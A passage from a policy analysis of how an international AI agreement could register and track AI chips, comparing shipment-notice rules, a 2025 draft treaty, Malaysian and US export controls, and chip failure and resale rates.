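The nuclear rules are a better model because they require notice of individual shipments but leave out small ones. An AI agreement could set the trigger at, say, 1,000 H100-equivalents and add together all shipments to the same country within three months. Like the effective kilogram, this unit would adjust for quality, so 200 new chips with five times the capacity of an H100 would reach the trigger without negotiators having to add the new model to a list.

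The paperwork would be manageable. If five million H100-equivalents crossed borders each year in shipments of 1,000, there would be 5,000 shipments. With one notice from each of the two governments involved, that makes 10,000 notices a year, a small fraction of what the IAEA handles. Inspecting every shipment would be much harder, so inspectors would have to choose a sample.

These rules would suit the hypothetical Eastbank site's sale of 15,000 chips to a company abroad in year 4. Eastbank's state would give notice two weeks before technicians packed the chips. Inspectors could check some of the serial numbers against the register and seal the containers. The two governments would agree on where responsibility passed, so that the chips always belonged on exactly one state's register. Matching the two states' records would also be easier than for uranium, because serial numbers don't change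 in transit, whereas two plants can weigh the same uranium and get different results. The serial numbers would help only if both states recorded them in the same format.

New chips are harder to follow than Eastbank's used ones. A manufacturer may send them to a second country for assembly into servers, and the assembler may sell the servers to a distributor in a third. A ban on onward transfer like Schedule 1's would prevent the assembler from sending the servers abroad, so an AI agreement would have to allow onward transfers and require a new notice for each transfer.

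The assembler's country could not count as a transit state either. Under the OPCW's 2008 guidelines, transit includes temporary storage only for a change of transport. Neither assembly nor keeping chips in a warehouse until a buyer appears meets that condition. The country where either takes place should therefore list the chips on its register, even if they stay for only a few weeks.

Assembly also changes what an inspector sees. Suppose 20,200 chips arrive at a factory, and 2,500 servers leave it with eight chips in each. That accounts for 20,000 chips, and the other 200 may be defective, kept as spares or stolen. If the factory lists the chips in each server, the register shows which 200 are unaccounted for, and inspectors can ask to see them. If the notice gives only the servers' serial numbers, inspectors cannot match the servers that left to the chips that arrived.

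Distributors could also exploit the three-month rule. An exporter could send 900 chips to each of 20 countries, and no single country would reach the trigger of 1,000, so 18,000 chips would leave without advance notice. Distributors in those countries could then send them all to one buyer, in loads that also stayed below the trigger. Counting all of an exporter's shipments within three months, whatever the destination, would make the exporter's shipments subject to advance notice, though the distributors' shipments might still avoid it.

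The saxitoxin exception could be a model for the small shipments that remain. If Eastbank imports its 300 or so replacement chips each month, its owner may not want to wait weeks for each shipment. The need is less urgent than with shellfish tests, since a data center can keep spares or run slightly below capacity for a while. Even so, the agreement could let both governments report small shipments on the day they leave, as they do for saxitoxin, instead of exempting them from notice. The verification body would then see all 20 loads of 900 chips and could ask why so many distributors needed spares at once.

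## A 2025 draft AI agreement with 90-day registers and 14-day transfer notices

Most proposals for tracking AI chips don't specify how often states should report, but a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, does. It would require a new register at least every 90 days and two weeks' notice before any chips move, so a verification body would learn of most changes before they happened. But the transfer rule has no minimum size, so it would produce a great many notices, and no article requires notice of a new data center before its chips arrive.

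*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft agreement to halt work on superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit that between 50 and 100 models had exceeded by mid-2025. No government has adopted it. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for it does not exist, and they describe their numbers as best guesses. The reporting rules are still worth examining because an agreement with looser limits would also need to establish where the chips were.

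### Why the threshold is 16 chips

Article V of the draft covers any set of AI chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, if links of more than 25 gigabits per second connect them, or if they work on a task together. Three standard servers with eight H100s each would exceed the threshold if they were in one building. Every set above the threshold would have to be in a facility that the state had declared and that inspectors could monitor.

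Owners could leave smaller sets where they were, but they could not split a large cluster to get below the threshold or rotate small stocks among sites to avoid monitoring.

Scher and colleagues chose the number 16 partly because of how long a forbidden training run would take on that many chips. They assume that an H100 runs at half its maximum speed, which is about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in a low-precision number format. For 16 chips:

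10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 0.99 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or two years

An owner of 16 unregistered chips would need about two years to complete a run that breaks the limit. With 100 chips the run would take 117 days, and with 1,000 it would take less than 12.

The threshold is also too high to affect ordinary people, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A lower threshold would be harder to enforce, and even 16 is ambitious. Scher and colleagues think authorities could find sites with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100.

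The threshold of 16 might still have to fall. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of AI capability to a third each year. At that rate, the threshold would have to drop to about five after one year and two after two years to give the same protection. This is one of their reasons for also restricting research on algorithms. The head of the verification body could change the threshold immediately in an urgent case, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the agreement's Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, approved it.

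### What the register contains

Each state would have 120 days after the agreement took effect to find its covered clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit its first register. It would then have to send an updated, accurate register at least every 90 days. Each entry would give the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers or other identifiers where available, and the interconnects that link them.

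The register covers interconnects because, with the algorithms of 2025, training a model needs much faster links between chips than running a finished one does. A hall with slow cables might therefore be of little use for training until someone replaced them. Replacing them moves no chips, so it requires no transfer notice. The register could be wrong about the cables for up to 90 days, unless the continuous monitoring that Article VII requires at declared sites revealed the change sooner.

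A register entry does not have to name the owner or operator. If one company sold a data center to another with the chips still inside, Article VI would require the verification body to authorise and track the sale, but the next register might look the same.

The deadline for the first register is probably too early. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues give a timetable in which authorities register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Owners should also have reported all smaller clusters by day 100, but the authorities would keep searching for unreported ones until the second year. A state could submit a register in good faith on day 120 and still miss many small clusters. A correction period like the CFE Treaty's would help, at least for clusters of fewer than 100 chips.

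Even a complete register would not be enough on its own. By the same arithmetic as before, about 130 H100s could finish a forbidden training run in 90 days, so someone could gather that many chips and complete the run between two registers. The transfer rule has to prevent this.

### Notice and approval before a transfer

Paragraph 6 of Article V requires a state to give notice at least 14 days before any planned transfer of AI chips, domestic or international. This is much stricter than New START, which allows notice up to five days after a change. The verification body must approve the transfer before it goes ahead, and inspectors may watch it. For international transfers, both governments also coordinate with the verification body on the route, custody and receipt. If a state has to move chips in an emergency for safety or security reasons, it can give notice as soon as practicable, and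 the verification body then checks that the move took place as reported.

At the hypothetical Eastbank site, where the first 20,000 chips arrive on 1 March of year 2, notice would be due by 15 February. If all five deliveries arrived on schedule, the site would have no undeclared chips, compared with up to 60,000 under quarterly updates alone.

Under Article VI, the verification body would also track new chips from production until they are installed in a declared cluster. A factory that it could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, which many governments do not recognise as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections under a separate arrangement, as it does for nuclear safeguards.

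The power to approve transfers goes well beyond the IAEA's powers, since the IAEA cannot delay a shipment of nuclear fuel. Article VI softens this power with a presumption that transfers within and between member states will go ahead. But the draft sets no deadline for a decision, so an overworked office could hold up a shipment by failing to answer.

The United States and China could also each veto the verification body's decisions. On a literal reading, China could stop an American company from moving servers from Ohio to Texas. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a related text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Under that draft, a council of 15 states decides most matters by majority, so no single government could block a transfer.

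The larger problem is that the draft neither defines a transfer nor sets a minimum size for one. Read literally, it would require two weeks' notice for the sale of a single H100. Scher and colleagues probably did not intend this, because in their commentary they ask states only to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, not to register every loose chip. Limiting paragraph 6 to chips that enter or leave a covered cluster would resolve the conflict.

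### Why broken chips count as working

A broken, surplus or retired chip would count as a working one until the verification body certified its destruction. Owners would need supervision to destroy chips and permission to salvage and resell the parts. Without these rules, an owner could build a hidden stock by writing off chips that still worked or could be repaired. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price so that nobody has a reason to repair them in secret.

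The drawback is that the register would overstate what a site can do. Eastbank replaces about 300 chips a month, so if certificates took three months to arrive, its register would include about 900 dead chips. That is less than 1 per cent of its total, and it would do no harm as long as inspectors could find and count the dead chips. But the draft does not require an entry to record a chip's condition, so an inspector would have to ask about each chip that did not respond.

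### No notice before the chips arrive

None of the draft's 15 articles requires a state to report a data center before its chips arrive. Article V requires covered clusters to be in declared facilities, but an empty hall contains no cluster, and the draft sets no date for declaring the hall. Eastbank's owner decides to build in January of year 1, but the verification body might not hear of the site until the transfer notice in February of year 2, thirteen months later.

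Several other provisions come close to requiring early notice of new data centers. Article IV requires a report before any training run above 10²² operations, but this covers how chips will be used, not where new ones will be installed. Article X allows challenge inspections, with access within 24 hours, but only if there is credible information about dangerous AI activities and the United States and China both agree. A building site would rarely qualify. An appendix on possible earlier steps has the two countries exchange data center locations and capacities once a year, but only as part of describing their most consequential AI systems.

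Two weeks is very little time to prepare a site for inspection, since inspectors might need to install cameras and power meters and check the cabling before the first chips are switched on. Leaving out a construction notice would be reasonable if the verification body tracked every chip from the factory, because an empty building cannot train anything. But the tracking would start with a large gap, since Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. A construction notice could be added in the annexes, which nobody has written yet and to which the draft leaves many details.

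### What other proposals say about updates

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a registry that would track each advanced chip from the factory to its destruction. Producers, sellers and resellers would report transfers, and reports from six companies, including Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, would be enough to start. Belfield sets no deadline for these reports, but the last recorded holder would be responsible if a chip went missing, so sellers would have a strong reason to report sales promptly.

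*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, proposes a more ambitious registry. Chipmakers would report their production and sales, and a central database would log each chip's serial number, owners, declared use and transfers. The aim is to detect violations almost as they happen, which quarterly reports could not do. But Al Ramiah and colleagues do not set a time limit for logging a transfer, and the database would be out of date whenever a company reported late.

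Baker and colleagues propose that a verifier check declarations periodically, at an interval left to negotiators. Their scheme has six layers of verification, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programmes. They consider a registry of individual chips useful but not strictly necessary, as a verifier could instead follow random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. Users with only a few chips might be exempt.

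Random samples are good at revealing large diversions and poor at revealing small ones. Suppose 10,000 chips are missing from a stock of one million. A check of 300 chips would find at least one missing with a probability of:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

If only 100 chips were missing, the probability of detection would be about 3 per cent. Sampling is therefore suitable for detecting the thousands of missing chips that concern Baker and colleagues, but it could not enforce a threshold of 16 chips.

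| Proposal | What the register would cover | Reports of transfers | Interval between updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | At least 14 days before | At most 90 days |
| Belfield | Advanced chips, from factory to destruction | Required, with no deadline | Not set |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Chip production, sales, owners and declared uses | Required, with no deadline | Not set |
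| Baker and colleagues | Large clusters, with individual chips optional | Random checks of custody | For the parties to choose |

The Oxford-led report by Harack and colleagues describes a trade-off between openness and security. The report is a study of verification methods, not a draft of reporting rules, but the same trade-off applies to the choice of reporting interval.

### A company that moves servers every week

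Northgate is a hypothetical cloud company with twelve data centers in one country. It moves servers between them to follow demand. Each week it sends five trucks on different routes, each carrying four servers with eight H100 chips apiece, for a total of 160 chips.

If each truck needs its own notice, Northgate sends 5 × 52 = 260 notices a year and always has about ten awaiting approval. Fifty such companies would send 13,000 a year, or about 50 each working day. The IAEA receives far more reports of nuclear transfers than that, but it does not have to approve each one.

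The delay could be a bigger burden on Northgate than the paperwork. Even if a customer needs extra capacity by Friday, Northgate must wait two weeks for the servers, because the emergency exception covers only safety and security.

A minimum size would not solve Northgate's problem. If only loads of more than 100 chips needed notice, all of its 32-chip loads would be exempt, even though it moves more than 8,000 chips a year. If the agreement instead added up all the loads within three months, as the IAEA does for nuclear fuel, the total would be about 2,000 chips and every load would still need notice. A minimum size would be more useful for a university that sells an old server every few years.

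Bulk notices would suit Northgate better. Each quarter, the company could list the sites it planned to use, the routes between them and the largest number of chips it expected to move. The verification body would approve the whole plan. Northgate would then send the serial numbers before each truck left and confirm arrival within, say, two days. The verification body would make four decisions a year instead of 260 and still have a record of every load.

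Inspectors would have less time to arrange to watch a particular truck, and nobody could stop a suspicious one in advance. This matters little if both sites are already monitored, because any chips that failed to arrive would be overdue within two days. It matters much more if the destination is new or abroad, or if the load is large enough for a training run. Individual approval makes sense only for those transfers.

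Confirming arrival would also fill a gap in the draft, which explicitly requires coordination on receipt only for international transfers. If one of Northgate's trucks left with 32 chips and arrived with 24, the loss might not appear until the next register.

### Objections on cost and secrecy

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would impose costs on industry. Many owners of small clusters would have to move their chips into larger monitored facilities and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not think this is too much to ask, since cloud customers already use chips remotely. Baker and colleagues are more wary of burdening small users. Their scheme starts at thousands of chips, and they suggest that a threshold of hundreds of thousands might be practical.

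Much of this disagreement arises because the thresholds are meant to enforce different limits. According to Belfield, governments had begun to apply extra scrutiny to AI training at 10²⁶ operations. That is 100 times the draft's limit, so by the same two-year reasoning the threshold for registering a cluster would be 1,600 H100-equivalents instead of 16. An agreement with the higher limit could exempt most small clusters from registration.

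Secrecy is harder to deal with. Under Article X, the verification body would pass every register, unfiltered, to the United States and China to support their own checks. Every other member state would therefore tell both powers where its AI chips are four times a year, without a right to see their registers in return. This would include chips at military and intelligence sites, because Article V does not exempt sensitive sites from the register, although Article VII allows less intrusive inspections there.

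Baker and colleagues point out that a list of who owns which chips is less sensitive than a record of what the chips are doing, which could include the trained models. They accept that an enemy might use the list to choose targets, but note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because a smaller country might not be able to deter an attack on its data centers the way each superpower could deter an attack on its bases.

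Companies would have their own objections. Belfield notes that the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. Belfield suggests inspecting only the largest clusters of AI chips. This would spare small firms from inspection, but it would not protect the big cloud companies, whose rivals would learn the most from a leaked register.

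## Notice of AI chip shipments in national law

Malaysia asks companies for 30 days' notice before advanced AI chips leave the country or pass through it, and the United States collects detailed information before it licenses chip exports. These are the closest existing rules to the transfer notices in the draft AI agreement. But both governments ask mainly about planned shipments, and neither keeps a register of chips' current locations. In December 2026 Malaysia had to ask the United States which companies were importing Nvidia chips into Malaysia.

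### Malaysia's 30-day rule

Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) introduced the rule on 14 July 2025 under an existing law, the Strategic Trade Act 2010. The Act controls goods that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction, and section 12 extends to items that are not on the official list. This allowed MITI to control AI chips with immediate effect while it considered adding them to the list. A government that joined an AI agreement might be able to introduce export notices just as quickly if it already had a similar law.

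Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, described a broader rule in its press statement than in the legal text. According to the statement, *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), all shipments of high-performance US AI chips now needed a permit. Under the legal text, *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025), anyone planning to ship the chips must give notice only if they know or have reason to suspect a link to weapons of mass destruction. The law firm Rahmat Lim concluded in *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) that, on a plain reading, a company with no such suspicion doesn't have to give notice. It also pointed out that the directive applies wherever the chips come from, so it would cover a Chinese chip with the same performance.

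MITI seems to want notice of every shipment. In its *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025*, the ministry asks companies to submit a form whenever a chip meets the technical specification or they cannot tell whether it does. A company prosecuted for not submitting the form could still argue that the directive itself did not require notice. A law implementing an AI agreement could avoid this dispute by making the duty to notify depend only on the chip's specification.

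The specification itself is a good model. It uses a measure called total processing performance, which is a chip's maximum speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

The main threshold is 4,800, and the directive also covers some weaker chips that have high performance for their area. Like a trigger set in H100-equivalents, this measure covers new models automatically, but there is no minimum quantity, so even a single H100 counts.

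Whoever intends to ship the chips must give notice, and MITI addressed the directive to exporters, intermediaries and freight forwarders. The form covers the model, quantity and manufacturer, the end user and intended use, the ports, the final destination, and the estimated dates of departure and arrival. Officials then decide whether the company needs a permit. Companies with an internal compliance programme may apply for one permit to cover several shipments, similar to the bulk notices that would suit the hypothetical cloud company Northgate. A company that fails to give a required notice faces a penalty of up to 20 million ringgit (about $5 million), or up to half that if it did not act knowingly.

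The form has no field for serial numbers, and nobody has to confirm that the chips arrived. Officials therefore cannot match a form to particular chips or tell from it whether a shipment went to the wrong country.

### Imports without records

The rule does not apply to imports. The ministry confirmed that companies can bring AI chips into Malaysia without a permit, in a statement quoted in AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). The statement concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and its Malaysian affiliate Speedmatrix, which had brought its own servers and chips into data centers where it rented space. In November 2026 the ministry was working with customs to find out whether either company had sent chips on to other countries, and had not announced a finding against them.

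Officials had visited the data centers where Speedmatrix was a tenant, but the ministry said the visits were routine monitoring and did not amount to clearance. Inspectors can confirm on such a visit that a hall contains servers, but to find out whether any are missing they would need a list of what arrived, which Malaysia's notice rule does not produce.

This gap became more awkward when the United States tightened its own rules that month. Malaysia planned to notify 117 approved data center projects of the new requirements once Washington had officially explained them, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani then told parliament that the authorities lacked proper records of chip customers and had asked the United States for the importers' names, a request reported on 1 December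 in The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

### What American export licences reveal

An American export licence gives the US government detailed information about a planned sale. The fullest example is the conditions for selling Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100, to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export control agency, used to refuse almost all applications for such sales. Since 15 January 2026 it has considered them case by case, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The US government also takes a 25 per cent cut of the sales (Loveless, *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China*).

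The applicant must give BIS the chip's technical specifications and describe the physical security at the Chinese site. It must confirm that the chips are not for military use and explain how the buyer will screen its customers. If the buyer plans to rent the chips out, the applicant must also list any remote users that are in China or six other countries, or that have parent companies there.

Before export, an independent American laboratory must check every shipment in the United States to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application claims, though it may test a sample. This is similar to the IAEA's right to measure nuclear fuel before a factory packs it, except that the exporter chooses the laboratory, which does not seal the boxes.

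The rule also caps total exports of each chip model to China at half the computing capacity that customers in the United States have received in chips of that model since it went on sale. If American customers had received 600,000 H200s, the limit for China would be 300,000. BIS needs the American total to apply the cap, so the applicant must also supply that figure.

These conditions give BIS good information about a sale before it happens but little afterwards. The rule does not require anyone to report serial numbers, confirm delivery, or tell BIS where the chips are a year later, although BIS could add such conditions to an individual licence. A Chinese buyer that wanted to sell its H200s to another Chinese company would have to apply for permission, which BIS would normally refuse. If the buyer sold them anyway, no overdue report would alert BIS. Under a treaty with a 90-day register,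 the missing chips would at least create a discrepancy at the next update, unless the buyer falsified it.

American rules depend on who owns a chip as well as where it is. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that chip sales to subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a licence wherever the subsidiary is, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026). An AI agreement would need a similar rule for data centers sold with the chips still inside.

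On 19 November 2026 a further rule extended the licence requirement to advanced chips sent to or transferred within Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. It also restricts data centers that provide a lot of computing to Chinese companies remotely. Chips for companies with American headquarters do not need a licence in the five countries, but the firm that ships or transfers them has to report to BIS, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This reporting duty is the closest that current American rules come to a transfer notice, because the firm can go ahead with the transaction and only has to report it.

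The new rule should eventually help the United States better answer Malaysia's question about importers. Before it took effect, many buyers in Malaysia did not need a licence. American export filings would normally name the first recipient of a shipment, but not a company that later bought the chips from that recipient.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make it harder to smuggle AI chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026, and by November the Act was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. It was not yet law in early December 2026. Negotiators were expected to release the defence bill's final text that month, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026).

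Under the committee's version, the Secretary of Commerce would have up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent to a foreign country or transferred within one. The mechanism would have to help show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. It could be an electronic location check, but a company's own attestation or periodic inspections of the approved site might also be enough. An attestation is a periodic update from the owner and has the same weaknesses as any other declaration, while a location check could reveal a move soon after it happened.

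Rehman, who stresses having no legal background, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, so an owner could prepare for them. This concern is reasonable, and New START addressed it by having inspectors name the site they wanted to see only after they landed.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

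The bill is meant to find chips that have gone to forbidden destinations. Even if it passes, it will not create a register, because a chip that moves from one permitted site to another might never appear in a report.

### Thirty servers at a Malaysian airport

On 15 October 2026 Malaysian customs officers inspected a shipment in the free trade zone of the country's main airport and found 30 servers with advanced AI chips, worth about $12.2 million. The papers described them as electric components. The customs department said the servers had come from one Asian country and were about to leave for another without the required permit. Officials linked the shipment to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including one in June involving 72 servers. They did not name either country, and the investigation was still open when Fortune published *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of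 servers with AI chips* (2026).

The table compares Malaysia's rule with a treaty under which both governments report each transfer and list the serial numbers.

| Stage | Notice under Malaysia's rule | Likely record under a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| The servers leave the first country | None | Yes, if that country had joined and the seller was honest |
| They reach the free trade zone | Due in advance if they are only passing through | No arrival report, which would stand out if the first country had reported the shipment |
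| They leave for the next country | Due 30 days before | None, because the shipper was hiding the contents |
| They arrive there | None | Only if the buyer's government knew of the shipment and reported it |

A notice rule would have been most useful early in the supply chain. Somebody probably bought these servers openly, and that seller would have had no reason to hide the sale. If the seller had reported the serial numbers, the officers who opened the boxes could have looked up the last declared owner and started their investigation there. Another duty to file papers would have achieved little once the servers reached people who falsified them, and it took an inspection to find the servers.

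The seizure does not prove that Malaysia's notice rule works. False customs papers are an offence under a separate law, the Customs Act 1967, so officers would have had grounds to act without the rule. A court may still have to decide whether the shipper had to give notice if the shipper had no reason to suspect a link to weapons.

The size of the shipment matters too. If each server held eight H100s, the October shipment had 240 chips and the June shipment had 576, both below a trigger of 1,000 H100-equivalents. A rule that adds up shipments within three months would not have combined them, because they were more than three months apart. An agreement with that trigger would therefore need same-day notices for small shipments, like the notices for saxitoxin.

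### How these rules fall short of a treaty

Suppose the hypothetical Eastbank site were in Malaysia and had a Malaysian owner, under the rules in force in December 2026. The Malaysian column uses the ministry's broad reading of its rule.

| Event at Eastbank | Notice to the Malaysian ministry | American licence |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 Nvidia chips arrive | No | Yes |
| The owner moves 10,000 of them to Westbank, its other Malaysian site | No | Usually not |
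| The owner sells 5,000 to another Malaysian company | No | Yes |
| The owner sells 15,000 to a company abroad | Yes | Depends on the buyer and country |
| 20,000 Chinese-made chips arrive from China | No | No |
| The owner puts old chips in a local warehouse | No | No |

The second row depends on how American export law defines a transfer. A move within a foreign country counts only if the end user or end use changes, so an owner can shift chips between its own sites without a new licence, unless the original licence fixed their location. A treaty has to cover these moves, because they make the register wrong about both sites.

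Chinese-made chips are the largest omission. When a Chinese manufacturer delivers chips to a data center in China, nobody applies for an American licence, so American licence records would become less complete as Chinese production grew. Malaysia's directive could in principle apply to Chinese chips leaving the country, but the ministry's public statements have mostly been about American ones.

The rules also depend on the policy of one exporting country, the United States. Malaysia adopted its permit requirement under American pressure, though its ministry says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. US policy has changed several times. The government issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips in January 2025, announced in May that it would not enforce it, and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026. A treaty's reporting duties would have to be more stable,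 or the register would have gaps for every period when the rules were relaxed.

Export rules also do not show where chips are inside the United States. BIS receives a total for American sales of the H200 only because it needs one to calculate the limit for China, and the total does not have to be broken down by site. Under an agreement with China, the United States would also have to declare its own data centers, and for that it would need a domestic reporting law in addition to its export controls.

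## Failed, repaired, replaced and resold chips

Even if every owner reports honestly, a chip register goes out of date because technicians keep replacing chips. At the failure rate suggested by a well-documented training run at Meta, a site with 100,000 chips would replace about 25 a day. After 90 days, a list of its serial numbers would contain about 2,200 errors. But most replacements leave the site's total unchanged, so inspectors can be strict about totals while tolerating some mismatched serial numbers.

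### How often AI chips fail

Meta trained a large language model on up to 16,384 H100s, as *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes. Over 54 days, unexpected problems interrupted the run 419 times. Meta attributed 148 interruptions to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' memory. As a yearly rate per chip:

(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 9 per cent

Counting every kind of GPU fault raises the rate to 11 per cent, but this is a rate of interruptions rather than replacements, and many faults clear after a reset.

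The difference between failure and replacement rates is large on newer hardware. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the software company Lablup, records 13 GPU hardware failures among 504 Nvidia B200 chips over 55 days in late 2025, equivalent to 17 per cent a year. However, some servers failed repeatedly, one of them three times and another twice in a day. The paper gives a date for only one GPU replacement, equivalent to 1.3 per cent a year, though there may have been others.

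Used chips can also be reliable. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo et al., 2026) describes a year of running 128 second-hand V100s, an Nvidia chip from 2018. The team replaced eight components, only one of which was a GPU. They had stress-tested the chips first and removed the weak ones, so an ordinary batch of old chips would probably do worse.

Two rougher figures fall between these extremes. Hoffman and Smith (2026) write in *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers* that with more than 10,000 GPUs, a 0.01 per cent failure rate guarantees a failure every day. If that is a daily rate, it equals 3.65 per cent a year. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates at IBM of 2 to 5 per cent a month, with many failures needing vendor repair. If IBM was counting eight-chip servers and one chip failed each time, the yearly rate per chip would be 3 to 7.5 per cent.

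| Evidence | What it counts | Yearly rate per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 16,384 H100s | Interruptions blamed on GPUs or their memory | 9% |
| Lablup, 504 B200s | GPU hardware failures | 17% |
| Lablup, 504 B200s | Dated GPU replacements | 1.3% |
| Cao and colleagues, 128 used V100s | GPU replacements | 0.8% |
| Hoffman and Smith, large fleets | Rule of thumb | 3.65% |

The number of chips an operator reports as failed depends heavily on how it classifies faults. The Chinese company ByteDance recorded about 46,000 failures in three months of training jobs (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*). Only 188 were GPU memory errors and 76 were unavailable GPUs. Almost 20,000 were errors in CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its chips. Either bad code or a bad chip can cause these errors.

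Operators probably replace a few per cent of their chips each year, so 9 per cent is a cautious figure for planning. The 300 replacements a month assumed so far for the hypothetical Eastbank site come to 3.6 per cent a year. Negotiators should not expect the rate to fall with each new generation of chips, since H100s have memory errors 3.2 times as often as the older A100s, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

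### What happens to a failed chip

Suppose a chip at Eastbank fails on 10 April and the next register is due on 30 June. The operator will first want to restart the interrupted job on a standby server. ByteDance's system removes suspect machines before anyone has found the exact cause, so it also removes some healthy ones. At least seven working chips may therefore go out of service along with the faulty one, though all of them are still in the hall. A register of which chips were in use would be wrong within hours, so the register should record only where chips are.

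If a reset does not help, a technician replaces the chip with a spare. Under Nvidia's returns policy, a GPU qualifies for replacement once its memory runs out of spare rows, according to *GPUThor* (2026). Each bank of memory has eight spare rows, and each uncorrectable error uses one up. The register then has to record where the failed chip goes.

| Stage | Where the failed chip is | What should change in the register |
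|---|---|---|
| A standby server takes over | In its old slot | Nothing |
| A technician replaces the chip | In a storeroom on site | The spare's serial number moves to the slot, and the failed chip's to the storeroom |
| The owner returns it | With the manufacturer or a repair firm, perhaps abroad | The chip leaves the site's total and joins the repairer's |
| The repairer refurbishes it | In a warehouse, then with the old owner or a new one | The location, possibly the owner, and any new serial number |
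| A recycler scraps it | Nowhere, once destroyed | The entry closes when the verification body certifies the destruction |

A chip's serial number is most likely to change during repair. A repairer might send back a different chip, or move a working processor to a new circuit board with its own number. An agreement should specify which part's number counts and require repairers to record the old and new numbers together. Otherwise, one chip could appear to be missing and another to have no known origin.

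Operators can lose track of replacements even when it costs them money. After a hardware replacement on the cluster that Lablup studied, nobody renewed the GPU software licences, so some servers could not rejoin the pool. The main training job needed 60 servers and kept failing to restart for hours. The operators fixed this by switching to floating licences, which any machine can use. A register cannot drop the link to specific hardware in this way, because it must identify particular chips.

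A fault record does not prove that a chip is useless. *GPUThor* describes a way to cause memory errors on purpose, and within 18 hours one of the GPUs tested met the condition for a return. The paper concerns warranty fraud, and the tests used an older design than the H100. But an owner who wanted to write off good chips might be able to produce genuine fault records in a similar way. That possibility supports the draft agreement's rule that broken chips count as working until someone certifies their destruction.

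### Retirement and resale

Owners eventually retire chips that still work. Cao and colleagues put the typical service life in a data center at about three years, in line with warranty periods. If Eastbank replaced a third of its chips every year, it would retire about 33,000, or 8,200 every 90 days. That is nearly four times the number that would fail at a 9 per cent failure rate. However, transfer notices should catch most retired chips because they usually leave in large batches, whereas chips fail one at a time.

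Investors disagree about how long AI chips stay useful, partly because a longer life makes data centers look more profitable. Cao and colleagues' estimates for the V100 cluster support both sides. At Chinese electricity prices, the cluster could run a small language model for as little as a sixth of the cost of H100s, including the purchase price. For a model with about nine times as many parameters, it would cost about 1.5 times as much as H100s over three years, because old chips use far more electricity for the same work. One data center may therefore have good reason to replace chips that are still worth buying for another.

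Chips that are still useful resell for little. A V100 cost $10,000 at its release in 2018 and about $60 in March 2026. An A100 cost $12,000 at its release in 2020 and had fallen to $1,900 by March 2026. These prices come from eBay listings, which suggests that a chip can easily pass from a large, well-documented company to an unknown buyer.

Old chips are weak individually, but a buyer can combine them. In a common 16-bit number format, the 128 V100s compare with H100s as follows:

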